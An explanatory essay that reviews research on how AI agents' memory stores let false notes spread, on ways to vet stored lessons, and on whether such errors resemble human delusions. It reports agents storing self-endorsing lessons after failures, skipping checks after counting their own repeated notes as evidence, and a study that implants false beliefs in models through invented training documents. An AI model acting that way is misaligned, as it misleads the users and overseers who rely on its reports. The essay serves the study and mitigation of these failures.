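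Building a belief about safety is similar to extinction, because the old belief doesn't have to be erased. The widow can collect evidence that she is safe enough now without having to prove that her neighbour never poisoned her, which would be harder to test.

### A memory store with no way to delete

An agent's memory can also contain true notes that contradict a false one. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in a store that an agent adds to but never deletes from. In the main experiment, the store began with ten records of an invented company's revenue. One gave the right figure and nine gave a figure that differed by one digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight records at random, answered a plain question about the revenue, and added its answer to the store. The prompt did not warn the agent that records might be wrong.

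The copy function $\gamma(\varphi)$ is the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a fraction $\varphi$ of the records it retrieves are false. If $f$ is the false share of a store with $n$ records, the expected change after one more answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta f] = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n+1}$$

where $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ is the average of $\gamma$ over the sets of records the agent might retrieve. The false share tends to grow whenever the agent's answers are false more often than the store's records are.

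This gives a simple threshold for a store with very few false records. If the agent retrieves $k$ records, the chance that one of them is false is about $kf$, and the agent then copies it with probability $\gamma(1/k)$. Its answers are therefore false with a probability of about $kf\,\gamma(1/k)$, which is greater than $f$ if

$$\gamma(1/k) > \frac{1}{k}$$

With eight records, a rare error spreads if the agent copies a single false record more than 12.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested this threshold with 36 real countries or regions and their capitals, starting with one false record in ten. The error spread or shrank as the threshold implied in 353 of 360 runs. They compared each run with its own copy rate, so this result is closer to a check of the arithmetic than a forecast.

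### Why runs end near one extreme or the other

The false share can never reach 100%, because the true record stays in the store. If the agent answers falsely at all 150 steps, the store ends up with 9 + 150 = 159 false records out of 160, the maximum share of 99.4%.

Most runs end near the ceiling or near zero because the copy function is steep. The table shows this function for Gemma 3 27B, averaged over 44 invented companies.

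| False records among the eight | Chance of a false answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 7 | 93% |
| 8 | 100% |

When six of the eight retrieved records are false, the model still usually gives the right figure, so the false share falls and the next retrieval is likely to contain fewer false records. When all eight are false, the model repeats the error, and the true record becomes harder to retrieve at every step. In two runs with this model, the first retrieval contained seven false records. In one run the model answered correctly, went on to do so 148 times out of 150, and finished with a false share of 7%. In the other it answered incorrectly, never gave the right figure, and finished with the false share at its ceiling.

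Chen and colleagues call a run captured if at least half of the store is false at the end. Of 220 runs with five models, 173 finished with at least 51% of the store false, 39 with about 31% or less, and only eight in between. The average was 79%, but only 18 runs finished within ten points of it, so it is a poor guide to what a typical agent would do. In their simulations, a reader that gave false answers at a constant rate, whatever it retrieved, often finished in the middle. The split therefore comes from how the agent responds to its own records.

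A captured agent may be reasoning well at each step. It has no prior knowledge of the invented company, and seven or eight records agree. Believing them would be sensible if they were independent, but the agent wrote most of them itself after reading the others.

The models often picked the right figure even when most of the records were false, which is harder to explain because they had no evidence from outside the store to show which figure was right. The average copy function also fails when the store starts out mostly true. With one false record in ten, it predicts that Gemma will copy the error about 3% of the time and almost never be captured, but Gemma was captured in 10 of 20 runs.

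In one version of the experiment with nine companies, all five models ended up mostly wrong about four of them and mostly right about the other five. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the company accounts for most of the variation, and that they don't know what mechanism produces the two outcomes. Perhaps the models treated one figure as more plausible than the other for reasons unrelated to truth. If so, some of the apparent self-correction is luck, and a copy function averaged over companies hides the difference.

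The models did much better when they had relevant knowledge from training. When the records were about real capitals and nine in ten were false, two models were captured in about 17% of runs, compared with 76% for the same models with invented companies. Knowledge from training comes from outside the model's store, so it acted as outside evidence. Training rarely provides such evidence about the particular server or customer in an agent's notes. A stronger model isn't necessarily better protected. With invented companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was captured in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20.

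### Early evidence, filters and labels

Chen and colleagues then gave the agent 15 true records from outside during the 150 steps. Only the timing differed.

| When the true records arrived | Runs captured |
|---|---|
| In the first 15 steps | 20% |
| Evenly spread | 33% |
| In the last 15 steps | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Adding a true record lowers the false share more in a small store than in a large one. One true record takes a store with nine false records out of ten from 90% false to 82%, but takes a store with 135 false records out of 150 only to 89%. If all 15 true records arrived at once, they would bring the original ten-record store down to 36%, but a store at the ceiling would still be 91% false. Early records also change what the agent writes next, while late ones have little time to do so.

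Each row of the table comes from only 15 runs, and repeating the experiment changed two of the percentages by one run each. With more outside records and 220 runs per schedule, early evidence still gave the lowest false share and late evidence the highest. Early evidence didn't always work, though. The nine companies that split four to five came from a version with 45 true records at the start.

A consistency filter doesn't help once most of the stored records are false. The filter in this experiment saved an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the retrieved records. When one record in ten was false, it helped or made no difference in all five models. When nine in ten were false, any eight records included at least seven false ones, so the filter rejected every correct answer. In a follow-up with three models, the average share of false records rose from 73%, 75% and 93% to 99.4%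 in each. Commercial filters often use signals besides agreement, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

Labels that showed where each record came from reduced capture in only two of the five models. The copy rate fell from 80% to 22% in one model but rose from 31% to 58% in another. When the agent is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, a label such as "written by the agent" is little help in judging whether a record is true.

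In all five models, the false share was lowest with labels that matched the truth, higher with scrambled labels, and highest with labels that pointed the wrong way. However, Chen and colleagues withdrew the stronger claim that the benefit rises steadily with label accuracy, because none of the models showed this when they added partly accurate labels. Scrambled labels also did worse than one might expect from labels with no information, with results closer to those of the misleading labels than to the midpoint.

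### How much depends on retrieval

All of these results come from an agent that retrieves records at random. Real systems usually rank records by their similarity to the question. When Chen and colleagues used such a ranking with two models, the results became more extreme. Capture fell from 53% of runs to 3% when one record in ten was false, and rose from 93% to 100% when nine in ten were.

The ranking kept returning the same eight records even as the store grew, so the agent mostly saw what had been there at the start. The ranking couldn't favour the true record, because the two kinds of record differed only in their revenue figure and the question didn't contain one. Two other ranking methods had the same problem when the researchers compared them on sample stores. A ranking might do better if the false note described something visibly different from the question.

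Applying the percentages to a commercial memory system would therefore be a mistake. The reason early evidence has more influence applies more widely, because it depends mainly on the size of the store. But a system that ranks records might never retrieve the new evidence, and one that deletes old records wouldn't have the same ceiling.

### Asking other models to approve a lesson

A true record from outside is the ideal remedy, but someone has to supply it. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, instead try to stop the agent from storing false lessons. They call this problem the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes a mistake and then saves advice that endorses it. An accurate record of the failure wouldn't count as a trap. In their example, an airline doesn't let customers pay for a change with a travel certificate. The agent tries it anyway, the system rejects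 the attempt, and the agent writes that it should try the steps in a different order next time.

Execute-Distill-Verify has three stages. Two agents that run on different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The two agents then review each lesson independently, using the task rules and the records of all four attempts. A lesson enters memory only if both agents approve it, but no one reruns the task to check whether the lesson works.

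Human annotators compared the lessons from several methods on a set of customer-service tasks for a shop. Traps made up 22% of the stored lessons with simple self-reflection, 11% with a method in which one model compared four of its own attempts, and 5% with Execute-Distill-Verify.

The review stage also rejected correct lessons. Of every 100 proposed lessons, about 80 were correct. The two reviewers together approved 68, of which only two or three were wrong. They rejected about 18 wrong lessons and 14 correct ones, so nearly half of their rejections were mistakes. One reviewer missed 40% of the wrong lessons and the other missed 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 13%, close to the actual 12%. Using different models may have helped, since two reviewers with the same misconception would have missed many of the same errors. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many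 lessons the annotators judged, so it is hard to tell how precise these percentages are.

They also tested whether the traps did harm. They chose tasks for which the agent retrieved a known trap and ran them 60 times with the original lesson, 60 times without it, and 60 times with a corrected version.

| Lesson in the agent's context | Repeated the error | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
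| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Removing the lesson helped, but the agent still made the mistake in 30% of runs, as it presumably had when the lesson was first written. Correcting the lesson did better than removing it, but the difference was only six runs and could be due to chance.

On new tasks of the same kinds, agents succeeded 85.1% of the time with memories from the full method, 81.1% with memories from the method that compared four attempts by one model, and 76.4% with no memory. The review stage accounts for only part of this gain. On shop tasks the agent had seen before, adding the review raised success from 87.1% to 88.6% and used about 6% more computation while building the memory. The whole method used 85% more computation than simple self-reflection. When one model played all the roles, success was at most 87.1%.

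Both reviewers had also carried out the task, so they may repeat their original misunderstanding in the review. If both models misread the rule about travel certificates, neither would vote against the lesson.

### Replaying the decision

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, check a lesson by its effect on the decision it came from. After a task, the agent chooses up to five important steps, judges whether each action was good or bad, and writes a lesson about it. The software then recreates the agent's context just before that step, with and without the lesson, and compares the probabilities of the possible actions without carrying any of them out.

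The size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$M = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar P) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, \bar P), \qquad \bar P = \tfrac12(P + P')$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are the probabilities without and with the lesson, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the agent has two possible actions, a change from 50% to 75% for one of them gives $M$ of about 0.05 bits. That is roughly the minimum for a lesson about a good action. A lesson about a bad action needs 0.12 bits, which would take the action from 50% to about 13%.

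A lesson about a good action must also make that action more likely and leave it as the agent's first choice, while a lesson about a bad action must make it less likely or make something else the first choice. Most of the 2,785 proposed lessons hardly changed the probabilities, and some made the agent more likely to take an action it had just judged to be bad.

On household tasks in ALFWorld, an agent that stored every lesson succeeded 73.4% of the time. Requiring a large enough change raised this only to 74.9%, but also checking the change's direction raised it to 96.3%, with 41% fewer lessons than storing everything. The best competing memory method reached 92.5%. In the WebShop simulation, the full method scored 73.5 and its closest competitor 62.7. The full method also used about a third fewer tokens, even counting the replays.

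These are large gains for a check that uses no new evidence. Some outside information enters when the agent's actions are judged, because that judgement draws on what happened in the task. But the replay tests whether a lesson does what the agent intended, and the agent could have intended the wrong thing. If it wrongly concludes that checking the disk was a waste of time, a lesson that stops it from checking the disk will pass the test.

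In ALFWorld, Yin and colleagues scored only the first token of each action, usually a verb, so the test can't distinguish a lesson to take the mug from a lesson to take the tomato. The test also needs the model's token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

### When to call for an outside check

The methods so far check different things, and the cheapest ones share the agent's mistakes.

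| Safeguard | Extra cost | Good notes it may reject | Errors it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the claim in the world | One action, sometimes slow or risky | Those that fail an unreliable test | Whatever the test doesn't cover |
| Unanimous review (Zhu and colleagues) | About 6% more computation, plus several attempts per task | 18% of correct lessons | Misreadings that both reviewers share |
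| Replay (Yin and colleagues) | Two queries per lesson | True lessons that change nothing at that step | Lessons based on a wrong judgement |
| Agreement with stored notes (Chen and colleagues) | Almost none | Corrections, if most notes are false | Whatever most notes get wrong |

An agent that counts its own repeated notes as evidence can skip a test it should run, even if it follows the rule of testing a claim when the expected harm from being wrong outweighs the time and effort of the test. Suppose a mistaken change to the server's time zone would take an hour to repair, and a conclusive test takes five minutes. An agent that is 60% sure of its diagnosis expects to lose 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes if it skips the test, so it should run it. If the agent first repeats the diagnosis in ten notes and counts each as new evidence, it becomes 98% sure. It then expects to lose only 1.2 minutes and skips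 the test, although it has learned nothing new.

The agent's confidence is therefore a poor trigger when a check is most needed. A better trigger would be the number of notes or actions that have relied on a claim since the last outside result. A hard-to-undo action is another good reason to check, however sure the agent is. So is an explanation that keeps growing to fit contrary evidence, as when Claude Mythos 5 decided that its simulation of the internet must be very elaborate.

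Some warning signs can be found without knowing the truth. Software can count near-identical reflections, search the log for failed commands, or use the Martingale Score to look for predictable changes in confidence across many questions. A reviewer in a fresh session can read the work without seeing the conversation that led to it. All of these methods raise false alarms, since a correct diagnosis also gets repeated and a cautious first answer can rightly become more confident. They are therefore better suited to choosing what to test than to deciding what to delete. Rejected lessons are also worth testing. Zhu and colleagues' reviewers rejected 32 of every 100 lessons, including 14 good ones that testing could have recovered.

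Asking the agent the same question several times, with different records each time, is another easy way to detect false beliefs, but it works only while the store holds a mix of true and false records. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and asked four models about them. The models gave the right answer 13 to 23% of the time on a single try, but at least once in eight tries for 63 to 75% of the questions. That disagreement between tries would have been a useful warning. Once false records reach their ceiling, leaving one true record in 160, only one retrieval in 20 would contain the true record, and the agent would usually overlook it.

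Monitoring should therefore start early. Whether the false share had risen or fallen by the second step predicted the outcome in 12 of the experiment's first 15 runs. Checking the first few notes about a new server is likely to be more useful than auditing a hundred later ones.

Some claims have no test that the agent can run. The log that would show why last month's export failed may be gone, and the widow can't observe her neighbour's intentions. If the claim is about what a user wants, the agent can ask. If it is a forecast, the agent can record it with a date and compare it with what happens. Otherwise the agent can keep the claim as a guess, with its source and the alternatives, and avoid actions that would be harmful if it were wrong.

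Chen and colleagues describe a memory design by Liao and colleagues that does part of this. It stores several explanations for the same observation, each with a probability, and retrieves them together. An agent that reads "time zone, 60%; full disk, 30%" at least has a reason to check the disk. But the probabilities change as observations come in, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how the design would behave if most of those observations were false.

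## How far AI errors resemble delusions

An agent that keeps trusting a false note behaves a little like a person with a delusion, but different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychiatrists faced this problem with amphetamine psychosis, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recount in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* In 1958, a doctor named Connell described 42 patients whose psychosis looked just like paranoid schizophrenia. When later experimenters produced the psychosis in volunteers, it went away within days of the last dose. The resemblance alone couldn't show whether the two conditions shared a mechanism.

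### Three conditions for a real likeness

Schulz and Scheuber set three conditions under which an experiment on an AI system can provide evidence about a human psychiatric process. The system's history must have caused the change, other explanations must fail, and the result must fit one theory of the human process better than its rivals.

Their main example is a 2025 study of GPT-4. On an anxiety questionnaire, the model first scored in the range for no or low anxiety. After a story about a traumatic event, such as a military ambush, it scored in the high range. A relaxation text then brought the score partway down.

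The first condition requires a comparison with an identical copy that didn't have the same history. This is easy with GPT-4, because researchers can run the same model without the story.

The second condition is harder to meet. GPT-4's training text describes how people feel after a trauma and how they answer questionnaires, so the model could have produced these scores just by continuing the text in a likely way, which Schulz and Scheuber call extrapolation. To test for this, they prompted three models from other developers to predict how a person who had read the same texts would score. The models reported no knowledge of the study but correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. The study therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from extrapolation, because either would produce the same answers.

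If training has changed a model's parameters, there is no text in the context for another model to read. Schulz and Scheuber instead suggest using a "told copy", an untrained copy of the model that reads the training material or a description of it. If the told copy changes in the same way, reading the material or description was enough to produce the effect.

For the third condition, they use experiments on learned helplessness. Dogs that couldn't stop a series of electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. One theory was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another was that passivity is the default response to long shocks, and animals with control learn to overcome it. Both theories fit the observed behaviour for decades. Then Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were stopping shocks by turning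 a wheel. Under the first theory, these rats should have coped well later, since they had been in control. They became passive instead, which supported the second theory.

### What the audit found

Schulz and Scheuber applied their conditions to 43 published studies of machines. Eleven fully met the first condition and 25 partly met it. No study of a model trained on text tested for extrapolation with a forecast or a told copy. In nine studies, extrapolation could not explain the results, because the machine had never learned from text or had received the same input in every condition. In 13 others, the study's own data supported an alternative explanation, usually because a description or instruction alone reproduced at least part of the effect.

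Only three studies compared a human theory with its rivals, and none was conclusive. In one, the results matched neither of two theories of disorganised speech in psychosis. Another compared symptom counts afterwards instead of first working out what each theory predicted. The third, by Schulz, had no told copy.

Two language models coded the studies, and no human checked their work. They agreed on how to classify 41 of the 43 studies but agreed less on whether each study had excluded other explanations. The search relied on psychiatric terms, so it probably missed relevant work in machine learning.

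The standard may also reject real likenesses, as Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge. If textbooks describe a human process well, other models will usually predict its effects, even when the model being tested does share the process. Only an intervention inside the tested model could then show whether the likeness is real, and researchers can rarely isolate the relevant parts of a language model well enough to do one.

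### Why an agent's own experience is better evidence

A state can come from a description, as when someone tells an agent that time zone settings break exports and the agent then blames the time zone. It can also come from consequences, as when an agent's tools keep failing and it stops using them. In the second case, nothing in the input describes the state, so the model has less to extrapolate from.

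People respond differently to a threat they have experienced or observed than to one they have only been told about. Olsson and Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group received shocks after seeing it, another watched someone else receive them, and the third was only told to expect them. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to see consciously, only the first two groups reacted.

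*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapted the helplessness experiment for a small language model. In each of eight pairs, two identical copies of the model played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Both copies then learned a new task. Only their parameters carried over, yet the copy whose choices had affected its rewards improved faster in all eight pairs.

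By then, though, the copies had practised different answers. Those with control had given the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and the others in 634. So in a second experiment, Schulz trained both copies in each pair on the same prewritten answers, with the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on the answers still learned faster in all 16 pairs. In the first experiment, copies trained without any rewards learned about as fast as those without control, so control seems to have helped more than its absence hurt, as the second theory of helplessness predicts. But the experiments measured how fast a model learns, not whether it holds on to a false belief.

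An agent with a memory store records the consequences of its actions as descriptions, which it reads in later sessions. After the failed export, for example, the description was "Cause: time zone setting". Almost any capable reader of that note would suspect the time zone, so the agent's later behaviour is weak evidence of a delusion-like process. The slot-machine simulation by Ortega and colleagues avoids this problem, because its agent became more confident in a losing machine by playing it, without any text to prompt that belief. But the simulation didn't test a theory of human delusion.

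### Symptoms that keep each other going

*Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for a deeper resemblance. It starts from the network theory of mental disorders, in which a disorder lasts because its symptoms cause one another. For example, guilt may lead to low mood, then hopelessness, then more guilt.

They studied twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and twelve symptoms, six of depression and six of mania. For each symptom, they looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to text expressing it. They could then strengthen symptom $j$ by changing the activity $\mathbf{h}$ at every token the model wrote:

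$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \lambda_j \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{U}_j \rVert}\,\mathbf{U}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{U}_j$ is the direction for the symptom and $\lambda_j$ is the strength of the push. When $\lambda_j$ is 0.5, the push is half as large as the activity.

Each model then answered the same 30 questions about its symptoms in 50 successive rounds. For each question, it could see its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one. Lee and colleagues strengthened one symptom for the first 25 rounds and then stopped. This activated related symptoms, many of which stayed active after the strengthening stopped. Depressive and manic symptoms each mostly activated others of their own kind.

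Lee and colleagues also told models to respond in a normal, neutral way. The instruction worked less well when several symptoms were active than when only one was, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly the symptoms were active. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but the extra resistance from several active symptoms grew with model size.

A state that outlasts its cause and resists correction sounds like a delusion, but delusions weren't among the twelve symptoms. The closest was grandiosity, and nobody tested whether a grandiose model would revise its claims when given contrary evidence, which an instruction to act normally doesn't provide.

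Another, simpler explanation for the persistence is that the model was still reading 29 answers it had written during the push. Text full of guilt makes more guilt likely, just as a history full of errors made new errors likely in the running-total experiment. Lee and colleagues reply that if models were only staying consistent with earlier text, they should have resisted correction more when the text expressed a single symptom, because such text is more uniform. They found this in most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, but the opposite in larger ones.

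That reply depends on what counts as consistent. Guilt, hopelessness and low self-esteem together describe a recognisable depressed person, and a larger model may be better at staying in that character. Lee and colleagues consider this kind of explanation too vague to test, but Schulz and Scheuber propose testing it by asking a copy of the model to play the character and checking whether it shows the same effect. Lee and colleagues acknowledge they haven't cleanly ruled out every alternative.

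### Is a confident error a delusion?

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a delusion more simply, as a wrong answer in which the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in correct answers.

Even a model with perfectly accurate confidence would have delusions by this definition. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 90 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its average confidence in its correct answers is 78%, so its ten errors at 90% are above that average and count as delusions. The count also depends heavily on how confidence is measured. For one Qwen2.5 model, delusions made up 23% of errors when confidence was measured by token probability, but 72% when it was measured by having the model judge whether its answer was true.

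Psychiatric definitions of delusion require more than confidence. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, describe how the emphasis has shifted over time from whether the belief is false towards how firmly the person holds it and resists counter-evidence. Xu and colleagues found that models asked to reconsider were more likely to insist on their confident errors. But the models received no new evidence to resist, and without any, it is reasonable to keep the most confident answers.

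In another experiment, the models did get outside evidence, in the form of 20 relevant passages with each question. The table shows errors as a share of all questions.

| Model | Confident errors, without and with passages | Other errors, without and with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 2.6% | 21.5% → 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% → 2.7% | 31.6% → 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.6% → 4.1% | 31.5% → 14.2% |

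Confident errors fell by about as much as other errors, or more. The models read the passages before answering, so the result doesn't show whether they would give up an answer they had already committed to. Still, there was no sign of the resistance to evidence that defines a delusion.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested resistance more directly by training models on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The models usually kept the more plausible false beliefs when told to question them or when another model pointed out contradictions in a debate. They often gave up beliefs that came only from a prompt. Keeping a belief that 40,000 documents support may be reasonable, but it is harder to justify when each document carries a notice that the claim is false, and such notices hardly weakened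 the plausible beliefs.

Models can also change their answers too readily. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then gave it advice. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. But it gave opposing advice more weight than it should have under Bayes' rule, whereas a person with a delusion gives too little weight to contrary evidence.

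### The unfinished human theory

To show that an agent's error is the same process as a delusion, researchers would need to know what keeps a delusion going. The evidence doesn't fully support any of the 74 accounts that Lincoln and colleagues reviewed.

Lincoln and colleagues combined the accounts into one framework, but they think even this doesn't explain why the same delusion can return after a remission. No account satisfactorily explains, step by step, what happens to a delusional belief when the person encounters contrary evidence. Lincoln and colleagues also doubt that delusions require a pronounced cognitive deficit, since healthy people cling to beliefs too.

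### Copies, resets and distress

Researchers can run a copy of an agent from before an error began to see what it would have believed without the input that prompted the error, which they can't do with a person who has a delusion. They can also delete the note in which the agent recorded the error. Diagnostic manuals distinguish drug-induced disorders from others partly by whether the symptoms outlast the drug. By that standard, a false belief in a memory file is more like a drug effect, because it depends on the file being loaded again each session. A false belief in the model's parameters persists across sessions, though developers can try to train it away.

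An agent's beliefs may also be less stable than a person's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an AI's beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that it is hard to tell a changed belief from role-play.

An agent can also act on a false note without the distress that delusions often cause, and Lee and colleagues say they aren't claiming that their models suffer. How much this matters depends on what a delusion is. If it is a kind of belief, an agent could have something similar without feeling anything. But Pollak and colleagues also describe a view on which the belief arises from a change in how a person experiences the whole world. On that view, a system without experience can't have a delusion, however persistent its errors are.

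### Three uses of the comparison

The least demanding way to use clinical research on delusions is as a source of hypotheses about agents. Research on avoidance is a reason to check whether an agent's notes stop it from trying a method that works, and the idea of memory confabulation led researchers to count false self-diagnoses in agents' logs. This use requires only that a test could show the hypothesis to be false. A clinical theory might be wrong about people and still suggest a good experiment, but a successful experiment wouldn't show that the agent has anything like a delusion.

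To show that delusions and AI errors share a formal structure, researchers need a formula whose terms they can measure in both people and agents, and which fits both better than simpler alternatives. Circular inference is a good candidate because it predicts how much confidence should rise each time a note is repeated. Precision accounts are harder to transfer because no single quantity in a language model corresponds to precision. It is also unclear which level of explanation the comparison should use. *Underlying delusion* (2021) distinguishes two concepts of false inference and examines how explanations of the brain's processing relate to explanations of a person's thinking. An agent's notes look more like a person's stated reasons than like signals between brain areas. Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish a common cause, since the same equation can describe compound interest and the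 growth of bacteria.

To claim that the process is the same, researchers would have to meet all three of Schulz and Scheuber's conditions. Suppose an agent blames the time zone, then gets a test result that contradicts this belief and is repeated in several notes. If the agent over-counts whatever it rereads, each repetition should weaken the belief further. If its prior is too precise, the result should have little effect, and repeating it should add nothing. Other models based on the published theories might predict either outcome, so a convincing experiment would probably also need to change something inside the agent without changing its text. If the agent then behaved as predicted, the experiment would show that the process is enough to produce such an error in that agent. Showing that it produces delusions in people would still require evidence from patients.
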